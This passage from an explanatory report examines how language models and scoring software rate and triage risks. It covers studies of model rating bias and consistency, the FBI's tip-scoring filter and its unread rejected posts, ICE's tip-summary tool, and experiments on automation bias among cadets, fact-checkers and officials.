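Models don't always compress scores or rate things low, however. In *PRAIB* (2026), five models reviewing scientific papers used the middle of the scale much less than human reviewers and gave more 7s and 8s. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every model flagged items more readily than the median human rater. A risk team therefore can't assume its model scores too low, and has to compare the model's scores with its own staff's.

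An institution also can't rely on results for older models. Models newer than the five in the Brazilian study are now in use, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with them. Their ratings could be higher or lower. In the essay study, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave scores that were on average 0.28 points higher than the human raters' scores, while the smaller V4 Flash's were 0.04 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, but these two models scored only 50 essays.

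### Forestry machines and steel news

Two other studies looked at risk work more directly, but neither compared numerical scores. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 2 7B, write a security assessment for autonomous forestry machines using 33 documents. None of the 12 expert reviewers found the assessment trustworthy. Its risk levels seemed arbitrary to them, and the reasons were often missing or made no sense. Even so, 83% said they would use the tool, and nine thought it useful for criticizing an assessment people had already written. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the poor quality is weak evidence about current models.

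*Large Language Models for Risk Detection in E-commerce* (Davoodi, Ginter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could identify which of six classes of risk appeared in 121 news articles about steel companies. The models tended to name too many, but GPT-4o still missed 20 of the 73 geopolitical risks and only 3 of the 61 financial ones. A register based on GPT-4o's labels would therefore give geopolitical risks too little attention relative to financial ones, which is similar to ranking them too low.

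The researchers also had a model write summaries for managers, using either GPT-4o's labels or the human ones. Another automated check rated both sets almost equally fluent and coherent, so managers could not have told from the quality of the writing that a risk was missing.

Two human annotators labelled the articles independently, then discussed the ambiguous ones on which they disagreed until they settled on a label. They also had to add new categories, including one for process risk, before they had an agreed set of answers to mark the models against.

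### Lower than the experts, or too low?

In Pinto and colleagues' study, the models rated security risks lower than 50 professionals did, but this doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models underestimate those risks. The supplier is fictional, so it will never have a breach that could prove either group right. The claim is even harder to test because only the ends of the scale have labels, so two people who expected the same losses could reasonably give a 2 and a 4.

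The professionals may well be right. Many have seen security fail in companies that described it confidently, and the more senior people gave higher ratings. But experience can also make people too cautious, because a specialist is more likely to be blamed for dismissing a risk that leads to a breach than for taking an unnecessary precaution.

The professionals' disagreement also makes their ratings a poor standard for judging the models. The standard deviation was 2.44, so individual ratings of 1 and 6 were both fairly ordinary. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter would have been below the models' average. A company that asked one professional instead of 50 could easily have got a rating as low as a model's.

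Using human scores as the standard can also reward a model for copying people's habits. In the essay study, the human raters gave longer essays much higher scores. Rangel and Davalos fitted a formula that used only word count to 100 scored essays. It matched the human raters better than any of the 18 models did, but few teachers would conclude that it measured the quality of writing better.

Human reviewers can favour a model too. In an early study, *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024) asked construction professionals to review risk plans without knowing who had written them. The reviewers gave GPT-4's plan 8.6 out of 10 and those of 16 experts an average of 5.7. The building project was imaginary, so again nobody could check whose warnings were right.

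To settle the question, researchers would need real suppliers and a record of what happened to them. Models and professionals would read the same questionnaires and estimate the chance and cost of a serious incident within a year. Both groups can make such estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models' probability estimates were within 6% of experts' on average.

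Suppose the professionals expect 8% of suppliers to have an incident and the models expect 4%. Among 100 suppliers, that is eight with incidents versus four, a difference that could easily be luck. Among 2,000, it is 160 versus 80, which would give a clear result. The researchers would also have to hide the estimates from the companies involved. Otherwise a company might respond to a high estimate by fixing the problem, which would make the estimate look exaggerated even if it had been accurate when it was made.

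Research on software vulnerabilities might provide an answer sooner. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had five families of models score the severity of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities, and found that performance varied by model and by aspect of severity. Official severity scores are also partly human judgements, but researchers could check both the models' scores and the official ones against records of which vulnerabilities attackers later exploited.

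### Does a model give the same score twice?

Pinto and colleagues report that the models' ratings were consistent across conversations and accounts, but they published only the averages of the five runs. Other researchers have found a good deal of variation. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the same question about risk five times each. Lasting differences between models and their settings accounted for only about half of the variation among single answers (0.54), but for 0.85 of the variation among averages of five answers.

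In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave the same results in all three identical runs, although Gemini came close. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports smaller changes in a simpler task, classifying the security of 200 add-ons for AI agents. Eleven classifications (5.5%) changed when the researchers repeated the prompt, and 18 (9%) changed when they reworded it.

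The choice of scale also affects the scores. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They changed one feature of the scale at a time, such as the number of points or whether it allowed decimals, and sorted the scores into low, middle and high. About 20% of texts moved to a different category. For toxicity, which like risk runs from none to a lot, the figure was 29% to 40%, and scales that included negative numbers had the largest effect. Giving the models detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference.

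The Brazilian study used only a 0–10 scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that models agreed with people least on 0–10 and most on 0–5. Some of the gap between the models and the professionals may therefore be due to the scale.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but if the wording of the prompt pushes scores down, it will push down every run. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, who work at a Spanish bank and an insurer, propose a test for this. A team runs the same prompt many times, records how often the model gives each answer, then changes the wording and repeats the process. It measures the change by adding up the differences between the shares and halving the total:

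distance = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …)

Here *p* is the share of runs that gave a given answer with the old wording, and *q* is the share with the new wording. Suppose a model rates the water company's contamination risk "high" in 70 runs out of 100 and "medium" in 30. After a small change to the prompt's wording, it rates the risk "high" in 40 and "medium" in 60. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different answers. With a change that large, the wording could decide whether the board hears about contamination. Testing a whole register would take thousands of runs, but a risk team could start with the few entries close to the cut-off, where a small change in score matters most.

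## The FBI's scored queue of public tips

A risk team can test the entries near its cut-off, but it cannot test warnings that a filter removed before anyone wrote an entry. The FBI has used such a filter since 2019. Software scores tips from the public, and the score determines each tip's place in the review queue. Social media posts that score too low never enter the queue.

A hospital with thousands of incident reports has much the same problem as the FBI, and the US government has published at least an outline of the FBI's solution. The comparison is imperfect because tips about crimes differ from risk register entries, and the FBI's score comes from older and simpler technology than today's language models.

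### Why the FBI sorts its tips

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the FBI's National Threat Operations Center received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day in 2024 and had recently received more than 7,000 in one day, a record. If each tip took ten minutes, an average day's tips would occupy about 90 people for a full shift. Paul Abbate, then the deputy director, said the bureau was using AI to prioritize tips "so that nothing is missed".

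No system can be guaranteed to catch every serious tip, but people reading tips without software miss some too. On 5 January 2018, a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida owned guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. Staff closed the call without passing it to the Miami office. Less than six weeks later, the man killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland. The FBI admitted that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life.

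In a June 2024 talk covered by The Washington Times, Cynthia Kaiser, an official in the FBI's cyber division, said that someone will always take down the tip, "but people miss things". She gave this as a reason for using AI.

### From a tip to a place in the queue

The score is officially called "Complaint Lead Value Probability". The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, described it in its 2023 inventory of AI uses. The software reads a synopsis of a phone call or the text of an electronic tip, then estimates the probability that the tip has "lead value". A tip has lead value if, for example, it results in a referral to another agency or a new entry in Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking threats, or if it contains a threat to life. In an undated version of the inventory, the department adds that the tips with the highest scores go first in the queue for human review.

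The FBI trained the software on past decisions by the people who review its tips, so the score is more a forecast of what a reviewer would do than of an attack. That makes lead value a proxy target, a recorded quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing its users care about. The choice is sensible because attacks are too rare to provide enough examples, but the software also learns the reviewers' mistakes. Unless someone corrected the record of the Parkland call, a model trained on it would have learned that similar calls can be closed.

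A score based on a tip's text also depends on who wrote it and how. A dull but accurate tip may score lower than a vivid false one, and the false tip could send agents to an innocent person's door. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that the public needs to know that the tool isn't consistently moving tips about certain types of people to the front of the line.

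The FBI has since automated more of the process. In a May 2026 article for Fox News, its director, Kash Patel, wrote that AI tools now transcribe each call, draft a summary and compare it with other open threats. Every tip still gets a lead value. If the software still calculates that value from the synopsis, a detail that the AI summary omits won't count toward the score or appear on the page the examiner reads.

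### Does a person assess every tip?

FBI officials have repeatedly said that a person reviews every tip. "We continue to have a human assess every tip," Jacqueline Maguire, who ran the bureau's science and technology branch, told an audience in 2024. But according to the 2023 inventory, so many social media posts are directed to the FBI that only those scoring above a set threshold go into the tip system for review.

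Both statements can be true, because a post below the threshold never enters the system and so never becomes a "tip".

| What arrives | Does a person assess it? | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Yes | A later place in the queue, and perhaps fewer reviews |
| Electronic tip | Yes | A later place in the queue, and perhaps fewer reviews |
| Social media post | Only if it scores above the threshold | No review |

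The order of review matters even if a person eventually reads every tip. Suppose 7,000 tips arrive each day and staff can review 4,500. At midnight, 2,500 low-scoring tips remain. If the next morning's high-scoring tips go ahead of them, some could wait for days, and a tip about an attack planned for Tuesday might not be read until Thursday. Reviewing tips in order of arrival would still cause delays, but no type of tip would always wait longest.

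Internal documents that reporters obtained for FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* suggest that tips could get fewer reviews. In a September 2019 email, an FBI technology specialist wrote that algorithms from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, were running on the bureau's servers. The specialist expected them to reduce workloads by sparing staff "multiple reviews on junk tips". But two tips in a small test "would have been closed in the new workflow". The FBI redacted the word for how staff had marked those two tips, but the context suggests that they deserved attention. The specialist warned that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this once this goes live".

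We can't calculate an error rate from the email because the number of tips in the test is unknown. The email also doesn't show whether the FBI changed the workflow before introducing it. But it suggests that "a human assesses every tip" could mean that one person looks at a low-scoring tip that several people would have looked at before.

In 2024, Kaiser described a safer arrangement in which software checks a tip's synopsis after a person has assessed it, in case the person missed something. A score used only in this way can add a human review but can't remove one. The FBI may well use its score both to order the queue and to recheck assessed tips. The privacy assessment that the bureau approved for the tip database in 2020 doesn't mention AI, so outsiders could not have learned about either use from it.

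### Attacks that the FBI says AI helped to stop

Kash Patel told the broadcaster Sean Hannity in May 2026, "We stopped a school massacre in North Carolina because we got a tip," and added that the FBI had used AI to triage the tip. He said that a tip from technology companies had also prevented a school shooting in New York. The Washington Examiner's report of the interview, *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks* (2026), gives no date, school or suspect for either case.

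The North Carolina case may be a federal prosecution described in *Carteret County Man Arrested After Threatening to “Shoot Up” Black Children* (2025), a press release from the US Attorney's Office there. According to the release, a man posted YouTube comments in late August 2025 threatening to shoot 20 children at a preschool. Google alerted the FBI's tip center on 31 August, and agents arrested the man the next day. The Independent reported that Google's message included the account owner's name and home address. The US Attorney's Office later announced that the man had pleaded guilty to making threats and been sentenced to two years in prison.

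If this is the case Patel meant, the court record supports his account of the tip, the threat and the quick arrest, but it doesn't show that AI changed the outcome. The press release about the arrest doesn't mention AI, and almost any reviewer would have treated such an explicit threat as urgent. The score may still have brought the tip to a reviewer some hours sooner. The FBI could show this by publishing when the tip arrived, when someone read it, and how many earlier tips were still waiting when it arrived.

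Patel also wrongly told Hannity that the FBI never used AI before the current leadership arrived. The Justice Department's inventory dates the tip score to September 2019, so any attacks the score has helped to prevent could include some from before Patel's time.

Patel's better argument is that with only people looking at the tips, "we would never sift through them all". A simple example shows how strong that argument is and why nobody can tell from the FBI's successes how much its filter misses.

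### Why missed posts leave so little trace

In an invented example, 10,000 social media posts arrive in a week and 20 of them are serious threats. The filter forwards the 500 highest-scoring posts to staff. Its sensitivity, the share of real threats that it flags, is 90%, so staff read 18 of the serious posts and nobody reads the other two.

Without the filter, the same staff would still have time for only 500 posts. If they picked them at random, they would find one serious post on average, instead of 18. Rejecting the filter because it misses two serious posts would be a bad mistake.

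The difficulty comes when the managers want to know how well the filter works. They have a record of 500 posts that staff read, of which 18 were serious. The other 9,500 have no outcome, because nobody looked. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The managers' record would be identical in each of these three cases:

| Serious posts that arrived | Serious posts that staff read | Serious posts missed | Sensitivity |
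|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 36 | 18 | 18 | 50% |

Every serious post the managers know about scored above the threshold, so a careless report could give the filter's sensitivity as 100%.

Some misses come to light when a second person phones about the same threat, or when investigators search for earlier warnings after an attack. But most people who post threats never carry them out, so most misses leave no evidence. The known misses are too few and too unusual to give a reliable rate.

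The two tips in the 2019 email were visible because staff had apparently already marked them by hand, which let the specialist compare the software's result with a person's. An organization can make this comparison for every item before it switches a filter on, but afterwards only for items that people still read.

Posts that the filter forwards by mistake are much easier to count. In the example, 482 of the 500 posts are harmless, and the staff who waste time on them will complain. Managers who hear only those complaints may raise the threshold. Forwarding only 250 posts would halve what staff have to read, but the record would not show any additional serious posts that the filter missed. Agencies that watch for disease outbreaks face the same trade-off between catching more and reading less.

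### How retraining can make the filter worse

Organizations usually retrain such software from time to time on newer decisions. If those decisions cover only the posts the filter forwarded, the filter's errors can become permanent.

Suppose 16 of the week's 20 serious posts are plain threats, and the other four use slang that the software doesn't recognize reliably. The filter forwards all 16 plain threats and two of the slang ones. Slang threats are a fifth of the real total, but only a ninth of the serious posts in the record. A model retrained on that record has fewer examples of the slang than it should.

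The damage is greater if the technical team counts unread posts as harmless, which is tempting because it adds 9,500 training examples without anyone having to read them. The retrained model then learns from two slang threats labeled "serious" and two labeled "harmless". It may give the next ones lower scores, so that only one in four gets read. Recorded slang threats then fall from two a week to one, and managers may conclude that people are making fewer of them.

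MITRE's *AI for Law Enforcement* (2025) lists "self-fulfilling prophecies" among the concerns about predictive policing, in which models forecast where crimes will happen and who may commit them. If police patrol where the model predicts crime, they will record more crime there. The model will then predict crime there again, and they will return. With tips, the loop comes from the posts that staff don't read. They find nothing in those posts, which seems to confirm that the posts weren't worth reading.

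Phone calls could prevent this outcome by supplying examples of the same slang, and a model that understands language better might recognize the slang without any examples. The 2023 inventory lists reviewers' past decisions as the source of the training data, but it doesn't describe when the FBI retrains its software or how it treats unread posts.

### Reading a random sample from below the cut-off

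The remedy is to read some of the posts that the filter rejected. Staff choose them at random, ignoring the scores, and assess them in the ordinary way. Then

estimated misses = serious posts in the sample × (posts below the cut-off ÷ posts sampled)

In the example, staff might read 500 of the 9,500 rejected posts each week, or one in 19. Each serious post they find therefore stands for 19 serious posts among those rejected.

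Finding no serious posts in one week's sample should not reassure them. With only two serious posts among 9,500, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains neither. Finding none would also be unsurprising if the filter had missed as many as 50.

The method works better over a year. Staff would read 26,000 rejected posts and could expect to find five or six serious ones. If they found five, they would estimate that the filter had missed 95 serious posts and forwarded 936, a sensitivity of about 91%, with a plausible range of roughly 81% to 97%. The estimate isn't precise, but it would rule out the possibility that the filter misses half the serious posts. The sample would also give the technical team examples that don't depend on what the filter forwarded.

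In this example, the sample doubles the amount staff have to read, and nearly all the extra posts are harmless. Staff could sample more heavily just below the threshold, where they would expect most misses, and give each post there less weight in the calculation. They would still need to read some of the lowest-scoring posts, because a threat in unfamiliar slang could score close to zero.

A modern language model could read all 9,500 rejected posts and pass the most worrying ones to staff. This would probably find more missed threats per hour of staff time than the random sample. But it can't replace the sample, because a threat that both systems failed to recognize would stay hidden.

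Human reviewers need the same check. If a second person reviewed a random sample of the tips that reviewers had closed, the FBI could compare its software's misses with its staff's, and might find that the software does better.

Most risk teams have fewer reports to check, which makes the job easier. The water company might use a model to pick out complaints that could point to contamination. If it gets 200 complaints a month and the model rejects 170, one employee could read all 170 in a day or so. The company could do this for a few months before relying on the model, then keep reading a sample of the rejected complaints.

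### When the model writes the summary

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that investigates and deports people for immigration offences, uses a language model to process its own tips. The Department of Homeland Security's entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a tool from the software company Palantir, in operation since May 2025. For each tip submitted online, the model writes a short summary, or "BLUF" (bottom line up front), and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts get the summary before they review the details. The tool is meant to help them find and act on urgent categories sooner.

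ICE's tool has no published score or threshold, and analysts can open the full tip, but the tool can still direct their attention. For example, a long tip about unpaid wages on a farm might mention only in its last line that the owner locks the workers in at night. The summary "Caller reports unpaid wages at a farm" would be accurate but leave out the most serious part. The model might then recommend a category for employment offences rather than trafficking. Analysts working through the urgent categories would reach the tip later, and would expect a wage dispute when they opened it. Experimenters have studied how far advice like this sways military and intelligence staff.

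The model always writes its summary in English, even when the tip is in another language. An analyst who wants to read the full description in English has to click a button to translate it, and a busy analyst may skip this when the summary sounds routine.

ICE's tool avoids one of the FBI's problems. Palantir uses commercial models with no extra training on the agency's data, so past decisions by ICE analysts can't influence the tool through retraining. But the model also isn't trained on which tips turned out to matter. Changing the model could also alter the summaries, and ICE would have no obvious score to compare before and after.

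A random sample would also help here, but reading rejected tips would not be enough, because the error may be in the summary of a tip an analyst did open. ICE could give analysts some tips without the model's summary or category, ask them to choose a category, and compare their choices with those of analysts who had the model's help.

### Overdue checks at the FBI

Federal rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as assessing its effects and monitoring it for harm. A use counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Officials presume that many law enforcement uses qualify, but they can decide that a particular one doesn't. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active uses that the Department of Homeland Security had exempted in this way, mostly on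 the grounds that the AI only supports a decision.

The department lists ICE's tip tool as not high-impact. The definition of "high-impact" fits a tool that recommends an arrest better than one that sorts tips. When a model puts an urgent tip in a routine category, the delay causes the harm, and there may be no decision that anyone could trace back to the model.

In January 2026 the FBI disclosed nine AI uses that it counts as high-impact and that were already in operation. It had not completed the required risk management for any of them. In August, FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had missed the 3 April deadline and had not posted an updated inventory. Neither that article nor FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026), from January, identifies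 the tip score as one of the nine, so it is unclear whether it is.

The FBI may have tested the tools even though the requirements are unfinished. Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer, said in August that a review board oversees testing of every use and that the bureau had sent some back "to the drawing board". By then it had approved 139 uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory. In October, Patel put the number above 140 and promised to keep legal guardrails. WRGA's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026), which reports his remarks, does not mention the overdue requirements.

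Outside scrutiny has not filled the gap. The Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's use of AI in *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but did so to check compliance with a defence law. The FBI told the auditors that it usually doesn't get the technical details it needs to verify any AI in commercial products.

The tip score should be easier to check, since the Justice Department's undated inventory confirms that the FBI can test the software and monitor its performance. The bureau may therefore already have estimated how many serious tips the score ranks too low. When FedScoop requested records about the system, the FBI redacted much of the text it released, including a section on "scores".

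## Advice from an algorithm in military and intelligence judgement

ICE's analysts can overrule the category that a model recommends for a tip, and a board can ask why a risk ranks so low. Both safeguards depend on people rejecting bad advice without rejecting good advice. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can do this with risk registers, but researchers have tested it with future army officers, people checking facts and, less formally, senior British officials.

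### Friend or enemy?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each and could see only part of the aircraft.

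After answering, participants usually got advice. The researchers told them that it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still being tested. In fact, the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice. A participant showed automation bias, in the form of a commission error, if they switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, and algorithm aversion if they didn't follow its correct advice.

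| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds counted as automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated automation bias when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these rounds, including the ones where the algorithm was right and nobody could have shown automation bias. The last row is more useful because it covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. By that estimate, the public were about twice as likely as the cadets to accept a wrong answer. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their rate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 4% to 12%.

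The figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. About half of the advice was correct, so the public got correct advice from the algorithm in roughly 800 easier rounds. Aversion in 718 of those would mean they rejected good advice about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The researchers write that they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the 1,592 rounds in the table must be nearly all the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, because 702 people had five easier rounds each and got an algorithm's advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds. The near-identical rates therefore don't show that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion was more common than automation bias.

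### Were the cadets better trained or just better at the task?

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%). For the public, the difference was negligible (11.7% and 11.4%).

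The cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. In the same analysis, a participant's background in AI made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

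The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the evidence, because no one in the experiment received any training. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also student volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. No lives were at risk if they misidentified an aircraft. The comparison between cadets and the public is also uneven, because the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

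The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used the survey to study how people's knowledge and experience of AI affect their response to its advice. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to check it.

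That explanation is plausible, but the percentages include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't show whose judgement was better. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 in the whole survey got both knowledge questions fully right. If the pattern holds at work, a risk manager who has used a chatbot for a few months may be easier to sway than a novice or an expert.

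### People who would have done better to follow the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the opposite problem. The researchers had about 1,500 Americans judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw an estimate from GPT-4o, such as a 70% chance that it was true, and a link to a Google search. The estimates were well calibrated, so about 70% of the statements with a 70% estimate were true, and the researchers explained this to participants. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate answers also improved their odds of winning a larger prize.

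Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and would have got 73.3% by copying GPT-4o. The difference was small because two effects cancelled out. Participants added a good deal when GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, getting 62% of those statements right, but they would have done better to follow the estimate when it was below 33% or above 69%.

Participants also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated 50%. This reduced effort did only modest damage. Participants still went against the AI's confident estimates too often, mainly because they were too sure of their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would raise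 it by only 0.1.

Those calculations rest on assumptions about how people combine evidence, and the result may not apply to experts. Agarwal and other colleagues found in an earlier study that radiologists judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI's.

A second experiment, with 2,000 people, compared ways of dividing the work. The figure for the AI alone is a calculation from its estimates.

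| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

The best arrangements let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases made almost no difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

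### How people can trust AI too much and too little

The same person can show automation bias and also trust an AI too little. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, and someone follows it on 75 of those 90 and on 6 of the 10 it gets wrong. This person makes 21 mistakes, 15 by rejecting good advice and 6 by accepting bad advice, while agreeing with the AI every time would have produced 10. A researcher who looked only at the wrong advice would report that the person accepted 60% of it, which sounds like serious automation bias, and would miss the 15 mistakes that came from rejecting good advice.

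The quality of the advice also differed between the two experiments. In the aircraft task, the algorithm was right only half the time, so any reliance on its advice was too much, but participants had no way of knowing this. In the fact-checking task, the AI's estimates were useful, and participants saw the correct answer after each statement.

Putting in less effort also doesn't necessarily mean trusting the AI more. A risk manager might see a high-confidence score, decide that the entry isn't worth an afternoon's research, and then change the score on a hunch. The register would contain a guess instead of the model's score or a carefully researched one.

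### Why better systems get less scrutiny

People who check a more accurate system find mistakes less often, so many of them sensibly check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

A risk register can become more accurate even as automation bias increases. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 risk scores wrong. Staff know it is unreliable, so they check its work carefully and correct 70 of the errors, leaving 30. A better model gets only 10 wrong, but staff have stopped looking closely and correct one, leaving nine. Staff now miss 90% of the errors instead of 30%, but the register contains fewer of them. The better model is preferable unless its nine remaining errors are much more dangerous than the other model's 30.

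The loss of effort sometimes outweighs the gain from better advice. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort when they had more precise AI advice. They made better decisions with the less precise advice.

### How well officials judge without AI

People who assess threats for a living might have a better sense of what they know than people recruited online. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested this with 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials, who were studying at four colleges for people in mid-career or later, made 63,130 judgements on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

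Of the statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true, 57% were true. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

Friedman also scored each official's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth:

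score for one judgement = (probability − outcome)²

Each answer's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Saying 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

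A random subset of officials first read an explanation, which took about two minutes, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a large improvement for two minutes of training, although the trained group would still have done better by answering 50% to everything. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. The explanation also didn't cover AI, and officials who become less sure of themselves may rely more on a model, whether or not the model is reliable.

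The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were assessing. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. The same tendency could make the risks on a register seem more likely than they are, but it would not do the same for a risk that a model had left off.

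These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better with more time and colleagues to argue with. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident rather than overconfident.

### British officials and an imaginary election threat

GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned a study of how AI-assisted intelligence should reach senior decision-makers. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) spoke to 30 analysts and other officials in interviews or focus groups, and ran an exercise for 16 senior officials.

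Under time pressure, the analysts search only the sources that seem most relevant, and they thought a model could let them cover many more. One participant warned that being unable to use AI on the growing volume of data could lead to "intelligence failure". But Hughes and colleagues point out that a model tuned to familiar patterns might search "the same haystack repeatedly" and leave the rest of the data unsearched.

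In one exercise, senior officials had to respond to a fictional threat to an election using results from an imaginary AI classifier. They questioned this intelligence much more than they normally would other sources, and wanted evidence that people could interpret to support it. They were willing to open an investigation based on it, but not to take high-stakes action on it alone. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, which excluded the others from parts of it.

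That sounds more like algorithm aversion than automation bias. However, the 16 participants knew that researchers were watching and may have been more careful than usual. The exercise also made the AI's role obvious, which it often won't be in real reports. The people interviewed generally agreed that most finished reports need say only that analysts had used AI, and that even this might be unnecessary for minor uses. A senior official can't scrutinise a model's contribution more closely without knowing about it. Directors reading a risk register have a similar problem if they don't know that a model merged two entries six months ago.

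Hughes and colleagues also propose simplifying the technical information at each stage. Analysts would reduce a model's error rates and other details to its accuracy and past consistency, and then to one confidence rating. This would spare busy ministers a page of statistics. But accuracy can conceal the kind of error that matters most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are real threats. A system that flags nothing is 95% accurate, and so is one that flags all 50 threats along with 50 harmless messages. Only the second system would be useful, but a single rating based on accuracy might not distinguish them.

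### Warning of wars and coups

Intelligence agencies also try to give leaders early notice of wars, coups and other shocks. This work, called strategic warning, has a purpose close to that of a risk register. In April 2025, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy concluded in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that no AI system could predict such events consistently and accurately.

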